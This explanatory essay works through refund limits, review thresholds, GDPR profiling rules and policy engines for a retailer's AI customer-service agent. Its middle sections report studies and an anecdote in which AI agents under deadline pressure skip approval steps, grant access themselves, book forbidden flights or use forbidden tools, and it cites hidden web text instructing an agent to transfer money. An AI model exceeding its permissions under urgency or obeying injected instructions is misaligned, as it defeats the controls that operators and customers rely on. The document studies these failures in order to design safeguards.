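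The clothing company L.L. Bean illustrates the commercial argument for using customer history. For a century it accepted returns with no time limit and no receipt, and some people returned items they had found in dumpsters or bought used on eBay. MIT Sloan Management Review puts the cost at $50 million a year, or roughly 30 per cent of annual profits (the company is privately held, so the profit is an outside estimate). In February 2018 L.L. Bean limited returns to one year for everybody. It then faced bad publicity and a class-action lawsuit, and some customers felt punished for what others had done.

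An experiment supports the same conclusion. Iowa State University's *Newly Published Iowa State Study Suggests Targeting serial returners* describes how researchers told half of the participants that a shop was shortening its return window for all customers, and the other half that the change applied only to people who had abused the policy. Participants were significantly more likely to speak badly of the shop when the change applied to everyone. This supports stricter limits for people with a record of abuse. It is weaker evidence for stricter limits on newcomers, who haven't abused anything and might resent the rule more than L.L. Bean's customers did.

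### Where a record misleads

An account's history may reflect several people's behavior. The six-year customer might share hers with a teenage son, or a small firm's whole staff might order through one login. The agent can't tell which of them is typing, and a single bad claim lowers the limit for everyone who shares the account.

Honest customers can look like cheats. The fraud-prevention company Signifyd gives the example of someone who often buys expensive items and returns those that fall short of expectations. Someone who is hard to fit may order every pair of shoes in three sizes. How often parcels go missing depends heavily on the address, so a customer in a building with an open lobby may lose several a year through no fault of her own. The retailer could compare her claims with those of her neighbours before lowering her limit. But it should be careful about using the address itself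 as a signal, since neighbourhoods often differ in wealth and ethnicity, and the rule could penalise people for where they live.

Newcomers are the largest problem because they have no record to judge. Some are old offenders, since customers caught abusing returns can create new identities and carry on, as PYMNTS's *AI Proves Effective in Stopping eCommerce Returns Fraud* points out. This is one reason to expect a higher p among new accounts, and so not to treat a blank record as neutral. In the example, p for new accounts is still only 4 per cent, so 96 of every 100 of their claims are good.

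The rule should therefore affect how quickly a newcomer gets an answer, while the evidence determines what the answer is. If the newcomer later reports a $300 speaker missing, the claim exceeds his limit, so a reviewer checks the courier's delivery scan. His lack of history justifies checking the scan, but not refusing the refund if the scan supports him. He can also earn a higher limit through ordinary purchases. If only successful refund claims counted, customers would have to lose parcels to gain trust, and most honest customers would never gain it. The retailer should expect some people to build up good records in order to cheat later, which further limits how much it can rely on a record.

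### A user's experience is a different kind of history

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy has the best figures on how trust in an agent changes with use.

The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could examine only single tool calls on Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build on its models. In Claude Code, the share of sessions with full auto-approval rose from roughly 20 per cent among new users (fewer than 50 sessions) to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

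Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, however, reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the rate nearly doubled but stayed below 10 per cent.

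The study also found that the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat, while the median turn stayed around 45 seconds. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Within Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On the API, people were involved to some degree in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

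Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API's tool calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent. About 80 per cent of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent of actions looked irreversible. These averages mostly describe work that someone can test and undo. The retailer can rarely reverse a refund, so its agent's refunds would fall within the 0.8 per cent.

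Anthropic lists a good many limitations:

- The data cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and the findings on experience come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software.
- Claude itself made the classifications of risk, autonomy and human involvement, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In validation, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the figures for oversight are upper bounds.
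- The API sample counts tool calls, so it over-represents agents that make many calls in a row.
- The researchers couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later, or whether an action was real or part of a test. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security evaluations.
- Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may only show people changing a setting to suit themselves.

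There may also be a selection effect. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been readier to let it run from the start.

None of these figures would estimate p even if they were exact, because the users were learning about the agent, while the retailer has to learn about the customer. A customer who has grown comfortable with the refund agent may just have learned which claims it pays. He also has no reason to interrupt the agent when it pays him a refund he isn't owed, so the retailer wouldn't get the extra monitoring that came with experience in Claude Code.

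The study is more relevant to the retailer's own staff, who bear some responsibility for the agent's errors. It gives the retailer a reason to consider letting experienced reviewers monitor a stream of small refunds instead of approving each one. Anthropic goes further, arguing that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is plausible for code, but Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in the conclusion. The agent's own track record is a separate matter that belongs with how the retailer combines its signals.

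### Legal limits on scoring customers

If the retailer sells to people in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what it may do with a customer's record. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability or behaviour. Estimating p from a customer's orders and disputes is profiling.

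In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that in such circumstances, producing the score is itself an automated decision. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

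There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something EU or national law might authorise, but that doesn't give shops a general permission. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

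A refund rule doesn't clearly fall under Article 22. A day's wait for $300 probably isn't a significant effect. Refusing money that the retailer owes under a contract is more serious and arguably has legal effects. The retailer can avoid most of the uncertainty by letting the agent approve refunds on its own but leaving every refusal based on history to a person.

The reviewer has to make a real decision, though. If reviewers refused nearly every claim that the score sent them, the retailer would closely resemble the banks in SCHUFA. In the example, reviewers would refuse about 3 per cent of claims from new accounts, so the score determines who waits but has little influence on who gets paid. The comparison is loose, because the CJEU was partly worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. A retailer that bought its scores from a vendor would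 be closer to that case.

### What a refused customer may ask for

Suppose the retailer refuses the newcomer's $300 claim. Under the GDPR, he can ask whether it used automated decision-making and request a copy of the personal data it holds about him, including his record of orders, refunds and disputes. Those data must be accurate. If Article 22 covers the decision, he can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for him, and have a person reconsider the claim. If a human reviewer made the decision, the customer's right to that explanation is less certain, but the retailer would be sensible to give one anyway.

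A second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), settled much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. According to the CJEU's judgment, Dun & Bradstreet explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her, including her score, suggested very good credit, but the profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

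The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed step-by-step description isn't enough either, and that the company must explain any gap between the result it disclosed and the one it used. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted much more, including the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores covering a year.

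The retailer's formula is simple enough to explain properly. The retailer could tell the newcomer that it considered the age of his account and his completed orders, that the agent pays claims from new accounts up to $200, and that with an established account he would have received the $300 without review. It would also have to give the reviewer's reason for refusing, such as a delivery photo showing the speaker at his door.

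Such an explanation also tells a dishonest customer how to get a higher limit. If the retailer regards some detail as a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Since customers may learn which signals affect their limits, the retailer has reason to prefer signals that remain useful once known, such as paid and completed orders.

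The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, separately from the AI Act changes already in force. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal would weaken Article 22. If the test of necessity depended on how a company had designed its service, automation could become lawful just because the business model relied on it. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says this position would let companies treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. One request from a disappointed customer would be unlikely to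 qualify. The Council still has to negotiate a final text (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and the retailer has to work with Article 22 as it stands until the changes become law.

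## Handling urgent requests

Waiting for a review causes far worse problems than resentment when the customer has a deadline. Suppose the newcomer paid extra for his $300 speaker to arrive by Friday because he is giving a party on Saturday. On Friday evening it still hasn't come. If a reviewer can't look at the claim until Monday, the customer may not be able to buy another speaker before the party, and the retailer may lose his business.

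Call the cost of that delay *d*. Review is then cheaper than paying at once only when

c + d + p(1 − q)A < pA

so the limit becomes

limit = (c + d) / (pq)

If d is $9 (an invented figure, like the retailer's others), the limit for new accounts rises from $200 to 15 / (0.04 × 0.75) = $500, so the agent refunds the speaker on Friday evening. For established accounts the formula gives $4,000, but the $1,000 ceiling still applies.

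The size of d depends on the domain. *Late but Valuable* (2026), a paper on language models that work to deadlines, gives the example of a laboratory, where a late answer about a cell culture can waste the sample, the reagents and the instrument time. In customer service, much of the loss falls on the customer, so the retailer also has to decide how much of that loss to count. If it counts only its own lost sales, it will set d lower than the customer would.

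### Claimed and observed deadlines

Now suppose the newcomer chose ordinary delivery, and the retailer knows about the party only because he mentions it. The delay might cost him just as much. But people who make wrongful claims have a reason to rush the retailer, so his remark is also evidence that the claim is wrongful. If they are three times as likely as honest customers to mention a deadline, the odds of a wrongful claim triple, and p rises from 4 per cent to 11.1 per cent. The limit is then 15 / (0.111 × 0.75) = $180, which is lower than if he had said nothing.

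For the $300 speaker, the expected costs work out as follows:

| What the retailer knows | Wrongful claims | Limit | Cost of paying at once | Cost of reviewing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 4% | $200 | $12 | $9 |
| Deadline in the order record | 4% | $500 | $12 | $18 |
| Deadline only claimed | 11.1% | $180 | $33 | $23 |

The ratio of three is a guess, and the limit depends heavily on it. At a ratio of two, the limit would be $260, so customers would gain by claiming a deadline. Claiming one lowers the limit only when the ratio is above about 2.7. The calculation also overstates the cost of delay, because it applies the full $9 to every request even though dishonest customers lose nothing they were owed by waiting and some honest customers exaggerate. If only half of the honest customers who claim a deadline really have one, the average delay cost drops to $4 and the limit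 to $120.

The ordinary limit of $200 lies roughly in the middle of these estimates. Until the retailer has measured the ratio in its own records, it could reasonably ignore claimed deadlines when it sets limits. It shouldn't raise a limit because of one, since fraudsters know that deadlines work. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraud against coding agents, lists invented deadlines, which the agent cannot check, as one method of persuasion.

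A customer can't create a deadline recorded in the retailer's own systems just by writing a message. The order record shows that the newcomer paid for Friday delivery before anything went wrong. Similarly, if a payment outage causes some customers to be charged twice, the agent can identify them from the retailer's logs and refund them quickly without relaxing the rules for everyone who mentions the outage. The $500 limit assumes that wrongful claims are no more common among express orders than among others. The retailer should check this, since a fraudster could plan ahead and pay for express delivery.

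### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a more general form of the choice between paying and reviewing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing.

Horvitz's rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. Let *p* here be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting is worth p times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one, and there is a similar sum for doing nothing. The two are equal at a threshold that can be written as

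p* = L / (L + B)

where *L* is the loss from acting when the user didn't want it and *B* is the benefit of acting when the user did. If L and B are equal, the program should act when p is above one half. Horvitz points out that doing nothing becomes more costly as a wanted action becomes more urgent. If a rush doubles B, the threshold drops to one third.

Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than a wanted one, so it makes sense when the agent is unsure whether the user wants the action. That gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. LookOut let users set both thresholds directly so they didn't have to assign values to the outcomes.

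For the retailer, what matters is how likely it is that the customer is owed the money. "Asking" means having a person review the claim, since a dishonest customer who was asked would say yes. Doing nothing is hardly ever best, because the retailer would be keeping $300 that it very probably owes. With no deadline, the agent should pay for the speaker without review only if the claim is at least 97.3 per cent likely to be honest. A deadline adds a $9 delay cost, which lowers this threshold to 93.3 per cent. If the order record shows the deadline, the claim is still 96 per cent likely to be honest and the agent pays, but if the customer only claims there is a deadline, the likelihood falls to 88.9 per cent and a person reviews the claim.

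That second effect did not arise with LookOut, because the user was the one who benefited from its good guesses and was annoyed by its bad ones, and had nothing to gain by pretending to be in a hurry.

### What deadlines do to agents

A deadline can also lead an agent to exceed its permissions. In November 2026 the product manager Vivek Vuppala described a case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing a workplace assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had told it to or tried to trick it. This is one anecdote, without data or the name of the model, but several experiments suggest the same effect.

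In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state regulation on buying from suppliers with an environmental certificate. Certified suppliers charged $5,200 or more for a toner order, while the others charged about $3,000. An employee then pressed the assistant in nine ways, including appeals to the budget, claims of authority and a deadline.

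The deadline reduced compliance the most. With a deadline, when the prompt stated the regulation neutrally and mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit, every model chose a certified supplier in 9 per cent of trials or fewer. Some models rarely chose one even without a deadline, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, at 8 per cent. But GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 84 per cent or higher to 9 per cent and zero, respectively. When an employee openly overruled the regulation instead, GPT-OSS still chose a certified supplier in 67 per cent of trials. Okamoto and colleagues think that models recognise such a challenge to a rule but treat time pressure as a legitimate fact about the situation.

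An added instruction to follow all laws, whatever the user asked, brought Qwen back to 100 per cent under the deadline. GPT-OSS recovered only to 45 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at zero.

In the experiment, the certified suppliers needed seven or eight days to deliver and the others needed two or three, so an assistant that obeyed the regulation might have missed the deadline. The results therefore reflect a conflict between a rule and a deadline more than the effect of urgent wording. The retailer faces the same conflict whenever a review would take longer than the customer has. The samples were small (at most 25 trials per combination), and ten of the models were open-weight models of the kind companies adapt for themselves, so the exact percentages may not apply to other agents.

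*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes how urgency affected whether an agent followed its rules when they conflicted with its goal. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a plane. It searched every train, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgency cues from the same impossible task, the agent explained that no permitted route was available and refused.

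In tests where the pressure combined deadlines with other obstacles, GPT-4o followed 71 per cent of the rules under low pressure and 55 per cent under high pressure, while its task success rate rose from 61 to 69 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell from 69 to 47 per cent and it also succeeded less often, so breaking more rules did not always lead to more success. Both are older models. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan first did not help. Hiding the urgency signals and setbacks from the part of the agent that plans reduced Gemini's drop in compliance from 22 to 13 percentage points, but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15.

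*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under six kinds of pressure, including time pressure. In simulated work on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, each agent had a permitted tool and a forbidden tool for the same job. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it, although when asked, they almost always said that the tool was not allowed. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of pressure. The permitted tool always failed, so agents could finish the task only with the forbidden one, and a full run under pressure gave them up to 13 rounds in which to use it, compared with one round without pressure.

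An agent may respond more to urgent wording than to the time remaining. In the simulated negotiations of *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents closed more deals when every turn included a short reminder to act urgently than when it included a countdown in seconds. A customer who keeps writing "urgent" might similarly influence a refund agent more than the delivery date in the order record does, although the study did not test refunds.

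Okamoto and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the prompt, such as sending rushed requests to human reviewers. Human review makes sense when the prompt alone enforces a rule, but for refunds it would bring back the $9 delay on every urgent request, including those too small to be worth reviewing. The retailer's policy engine can block any refund above the limit however the agent reacts to the customer's message, so only the larger requests need human review.

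### Options between paying and waiting

When an urgent request exceeds the limit, the agent can often take a useful step immediately, especially one the retailer can undo, instead of leaving the whole request in the ordinary approval queue. For the newcomer, the agent could prepare a replacement speaker for dispatch, and a reviewer could stop the parcel before it leaves the warehouse. Once the parcel has left, sending a replacement is little safer than giving a refund. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise an agent as it works, similarly takes reversibility into account. Its screening model sends a proposed action for human approval if the action would be irreversible or hard to undo, or if the model is uncertain.

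The agent can also do part of what the customer wants. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, gives credit to an agent that completes the safe parts of a high-stakes task and refuses the dangerous part. Horvitz likewise recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week.

Partial payment has limited appeal because the retailer still has to pay for the review. When the deadline is claimed but unverified, each dollar paid before review costs about 8 cents in wrongful payments that the reviewer would have prevented, so paying $60 at once costs about $5. That is worth doing if $60 is enough to hire a speaker for the party, which would remove most of the $9 delay cost, but not if the customer needs the whole $300.

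A temporary hold is better when the customer fears an ongoing loss. Suppose the six-year customer writes that someone has broken into her account and asks the agent to switch her refunds to a new card immediately. The agent can freeze all payouts at once but wait to change the card until she passes the identity check and a person reviews the change. The freeze keeps the thief from getting anything more if she is telling the truth, and at worst delays her next refund if the message came from an impostor. Holds can be a nuisance, so the retailer should ensure that each one expires or reaches a reviewer within a set time.

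A faster review queue reduces d while keeping the review. Suppose a priority review costs $7 instead of $6, but a reviewer decides within the hour, so the delay costs only $1. The limit for an express order falls from $500 to about $267, which makes the $300 speaker worth reviewing. Faster review is also the safest response to a claimed deadline, because a customer who lies about one gains a place in the queue but no money. Honest customers with real deadlines will wait longer if everybody learns to claim one, so the retailer might allow each customer one priority review every few months. The queue also needs someone on duty on a Friday evening. In Vuppala's proposed design, the agent can offer the request to a backup approver when the usual one is away, if company policy names a backup.

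Permissions granted in a hurry tend to outlast the reason for them. To prevent this, Vuppala makes each one cover a single action and expire if unused. If the employee asks for a different dashboard, or for more than viewing rights, she has to confirm again. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), each confirmation likewise lets the customer-service agent execute one unchanged action once. When a customer explains why she wants to cancel, her explanation fills in a missing fact but doesn't authorise the cancellation. The retailer could treat a deadline the same way. During the payment outage, it might raise the limit to $500 until midnight for the affected orders. The expiry would limit the number of bad payments, but it wouldn't make any given payment less likely to be bad.

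Finally, the agent can pay at once and a person can review every such payment afterwards. This removes the delay but makes the review less valuable, because the retailer has to recover any money it paid wrongly. Suppose the retailer pays urgent refunds as store credit, with the customer's agreement, and can cancel half the value when a reviewer finds a wrongful claim. For express orders from new accounts, the cheapest option is then to pay without review up to $400, pay first and review afterwards between $400 and $600, and review first above $600. If the retailer pays to a card and recovers almost nothing, there is no range in which reviewing afterwards is cheapest. Reviews afterwards would still provide data on p, but the random sample that the retailer already checks provides it more cheaply.

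### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have used "break-glass" access to patient records for decades. Their record systems normally limit staff to the patients they are treating, but a doctor in an emergency department may need the file of an unconscious stranger. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes an arrangement in which a clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency but has to give a justification. The system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards.

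The case for an emergency override is strong because a delay can lead to someone's death. But an override can also expose private information, and a later review can't make people forget what they read. Whether the override is acceptable therefore depends on staff using it rarely enough for someone to check its use, and on their knowing that someone will.

Hospital staff have not always kept their use of access exceptions rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's patient record system that relied heavily on such exceptions, and concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures from a study of access control in Norway. Through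 "self-authorization", 12,298 staff, about 45 per cent of the system's users, opened about half of 100,000 patient records. The two accounts may rest on the same logs, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Care is unpredictable and patients move between departments, so many of the staff who authorised themselves may have had a good reason that the ordinary rules didn't anticipate. Neither figure shows that they were snooping. If half of all records need an exception, the ordinary rules are probably wrong. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, supports this reading, noting that researchers had proposed many models of access control for healthcare but published little on what healthcare required of them.

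Routine use of emergency overrides also undermines their review. If 50,000 records were opened this way and each check took five minutes (an invented figure), checking every record once would take more than 4,000 hours. Auditors could check a sample, but they could no longer use overrides to choose it, because overrides would be about as common as normal access. The law may still require the checks. According to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, guidance from Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, all care providers must follow up their access logs systematically. The guidance gives little indication of how many improper accesses the checks find. Software can reduce the work by matching each access against appointments and admissions, so that people examine only those without an obvious explanation.

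The retailer's urgent refunds could develop the same problem. Customers would learn to cite deadlines to get paid, and staff would start marking claims as urgent to clear the queue. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless cases also tend to check the next one less carefully. The retailer can protect itself by reserving the fast route for requests with observed deadlines and counting every urgent refund towards the customer's cap on unreviewed exposure.

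The retailer should also decide in advance what share of urgent refunds is too high. If it expects 2 per cent of refunds to be urgent and the share reaches 15 per cent (both figures invented), it should find out why before hiring more reviewers. The cause may be a courier that keeps missing its Friday deliveries, in which case the retailer needs a different courier or a higher ordinary limit for those orders. If most of the increase comes from new accounts claiming just under $500, the retailer has a fraud problem and should lower the urgent limit until it knows the new value of p.

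## Combining the signals and enforcing the result

A refund can be subject to a ceiling for that type of action, a limit based on the customer's history, an adjustment for recorded deadlines and a cap on unreviewed exposure. The retailer has to combine these into one decision.

### Required conditions and weighted scores

The retailer could combine its signals with either type of engine that NIST distinguishes, a criteria-based one that sets required conditions or a score-based one that uses weighted points.

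With a score, a customer can have an occasional bad result and still qualify. If the retailer instead required customers to meet ten conditions, and an honest customer had a 97 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, about 26 per cent of honest customers would fail at least one. A score can also combine several faint warning signs, none of which would justify a refusal by itself.

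A weighted score can let strong signals hide a dangerous one. In an invented example, account history counts for half of the score, the delivery record for 30 per cent and the payment destination for 20 per cent, and the agent pays any claim that scores at least 70 out of 100. An established customer with 95 points for history and 95 for the delivery record scores 76 even if the destination gets zero, so the agent would send the money to a bank account the retailer had never seen.

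Signals should offset each other only when they are evidence about the same question. In the retailer's example, a past chargeback raises the odds of a wrongful claim tenfold, but a long record of honest orders still counts in the customer's favour, because both signals bear on whether she is honest. New payout details raise the separate question of whether the person typing is the account holder. Six years of orders are no evidence of that, and an impostor who has taken over the account benefits from the same record.

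Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks*, come to a similar view about company networks. They list 29 attributes that can raise trust in a request, such as a familiar login time or up-to-date software, and sort them by whether they concern the user, the device or the communication channel. Because a trustworthy device can make up for an untrustworthy user in a single total score, they propose three separate scores, each of which has to pass the threshold. This requires experts to set more weights and makes it harder to match each score with a suitable level of risk.

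The retailer can still use a score to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrongful, and prevent harmful offsetting with three rules. A good score never raises a ceiling. For yes-or-no decisions, a refusal overrides any permission, so if the account holder has reported her password stolen, no payout goes through, however good her history. Where several limits apply, the lowest one counts. Under this last rule, adding a limit can only make the scheme stricter, so the retailer should drop any that delay customers without preventing losses.

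### Trust scores with a moving threshold

Most of the research that Bradatsch and colleagues reviewed compares trust scores with a fixed threshold and gives little guidance on how to set it. Their own method calculates the threshold for each request from nine risk attributes, including the sensitivity of the data, the type of action and whether the network is under attack.

In the simpler version of their method, the engine separately adds up the points a user earns and the points of risk in the request. An employee called Alice earns 5 points for entering the right password, but the code server she wants to use has outdated software, which adds 10 points of risk. The engine refuses her because 5 is less than 10.

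The finer version uses subjective logic, which treats a lack of evidence differently from evidence against someone. Each attribute produces a degree of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which sum to 1, and a base rate *a* that stands in for missing evidence. The score is

P = b + u × a

In the paper's example, Alice gets her password right after five failed attempts, which gives b = 0.2, d = 0.6, u = 0.2 and a = 0.5, so P = 0.3. The risk for a server with current software is 0.1. Alice's user score passes, although it represents only a 30 per cent chance that she is trustworthy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an impostor could do with the server, but the comparison accounts for damage only indirectly, through attributes such as data sensitivity.

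Bradatsch and colleagues let a strong trust attribute partly offset a weak one for the same user, but they treat risks as cumulative, because updating one program doesn't repair an outdated operating system underneath it.

The prototype took 7 per cent longer to decide when it recalculated the threshold for every request (317 milliseconds instead of 296 in one test with the simpler method). The attributes had dummy values, so the test measured speed, not the quality of the decisions.

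Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, apply a moving standard to language-model agents. In their framework a permission isn't something an agent holds in advance. The system allows an action only if the current state of trust is high enough to bound its risk:

trust / risk ≥ θ

θ has two values. Above the higher one the agent acts, between the two a person has to confirm, and below the lower one the system blocks the action. Horvitz's LookOut also had two thresholds, but below the lower one it left the user alone.

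Trust is the product of five factors: the reliability of the information's source, the model's confidence, the consistency of its reasoning, the trustworthiness of the tool and the safety of the tool's output. Risk is the highest of three ratings, which cover the confidentiality of the data, the irreversibility of the action and how far damage could spread.

Multiplying the factors makes it hard for a high score to offset a low one. In one of the paper's examples, text hidden in a web advertisement instructs a phone agent to transfer money. The agent reads the text with a confidence of 0.9, but web content gets only 0.1 for reliability, and the transfer gets 0.3 because it is unrelated to what the user was doing. The product is 0.027, while the average of the three would be 0.43. With a risk of 1.0, the ratio of trust to risk is also 0.027, far below the required 1.5. The drawback is that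 small doubts also compound. An agent that scores 0.9 on all five factors has a trust of only 0.59, and any factor the designer adds will lower it further.

Using the largest individual risk as the overall risk prevents a similar mistake, since an irreversible action isn't safe just because it affects only one person. But it treats three moderate risks as no worse than one, which conflicts with Bradatsch and colleagues' view that risks add up.

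The paper's thresholds block some actions however trustworthy the agent is. Trust cannot exceed 1, so an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach the required trust-to-risk ratio of 1.5. The same limit undermines the paper's other example, in which a phone agent buying tickets taps so fast that other companies' anti-bot systems freeze the user's accounts. Shi and colleagues calculate a ratio of 0.2 against a required 1.2 and conclude that their method would have prevented this. But with a risk of 0.9, even perfect trust would give a ratio of only 1.11, so the agent would also have failed the test if it had tapped at a normal speed. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper offers its framework as a way to organise research, not as a rigid guide.

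The retailer's own limit can take the same form. The agent pays without review when A ≤ c/(pq), which is the same as

(1/p) / A ≥ q / c

Here 1/p corresponds to trust, the amount is the risk, and the threshold is 0.75/6 = 0.125. The advantage of this version is that the retailer can estimate p, q and c from its records and knows what happens if they are wrong. It is much less clear how anyone would find out that trust in an agent's intention should have been 0.4 instead of 0.3.

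### Three requests under the combined rule

The retailer uses conditions for facts that must be true, an estimate of p for the customer's limit, and the lowest limit for the final decision. For each action that the agent proposes, the policy engine goes through these steps:

1. It refuses any action that is not on the retailer's list.
2. It refuses the action if a required condition fails. For a refund, the customer must have logged in, the order must belong to that account, and total refunds on the order must not exceed the price paid.
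3. It blocks all payouts if there is a hold on the account, for example after a report of a stolen password.
4. It works out the customer's limit from her history and any deadline in the order record.
5. It takes the lowest of that limit, the ceiling for the action and whatever remains of the customer's exposure cap.
6. It permits the action if the amount is within the lowest limit, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer.

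The exposure caps, also invented, are $500 in any 30 days for new accounts and $2,000 for established ones. None of the three customers below has a recorded deadline or has had a refund in the past 30 days.

| | New account, $150 | Established account, $900 | Established account, $300 to new payout details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required conditions | Met | Met | Met |
| Customer's limit | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
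| Ceiling for the action | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 for the change of details |
| Left under the exposure cap | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Lowest limit | $200 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Result | Agent pays | Agent pays | Identity check, then review |

The agent pays the new customer's $150 refund without review because a review would cost $6 and save only $4.50 on average. It also pays the established customer's $900 refund without review, since a review would save only about $3.40. The larger refund has the lower expected loss, $4.50 compared with $6.

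In the third case, the agent proposes two actions. A $300 refund to the existing card would go through by itself, and the customer can still choose that. Changing payout details has a ceiling of zero, even with her good history, so to get the money in the new account, she has to pass the identity check and wait for a reviewer, who sees both requests together.

This works only if the agent has no other way to redirect a payment. If the refund tool accepted an account number, the agent could pay $300 to the new account without calling the tool that changes payout details. The refund tool should therefore have no destination field and always use the details on file.

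If a new customer makes the series of $190 claims described earlier, the agent pays the first two, a total of $380. That leaves $120 under the exposure cap, so the third claim goes to a reviewer.

### An agent's own record

An agent's past performance can also limit its permissions. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon Web Services in August 2026, describes a design in which agents gain wider permissions through reliable work and lose them when their performance declines.

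A scoring engine gives each agent between 0 and 100 points for its last 50 actions. The total combines five dimensions:

- *Accuracy* (25 per cent) measures whether the agent completes tasks correctly.
- *Safety* (20 per cent) measures whether it respects boundaries and keeps to permitted tools.
- *Consistency* (20 per cent) measures how stable its pattern of tool use is.
- *Compliance* (20 per cent) measures whether it obeys its guardrails and reasons before acting.
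- *Efficiency* (15 per cent) measures whether it avoids needless retries and wasted resources.

The score determines which of four tiers the agent belongs to. The third column applies AWS's rule that promotion requires 5 points more than the bottom of the new tier's range:

| Tier | Score range | Needed for promotion | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list, with only two tools visible |
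| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, but a person approves high-risk actions |
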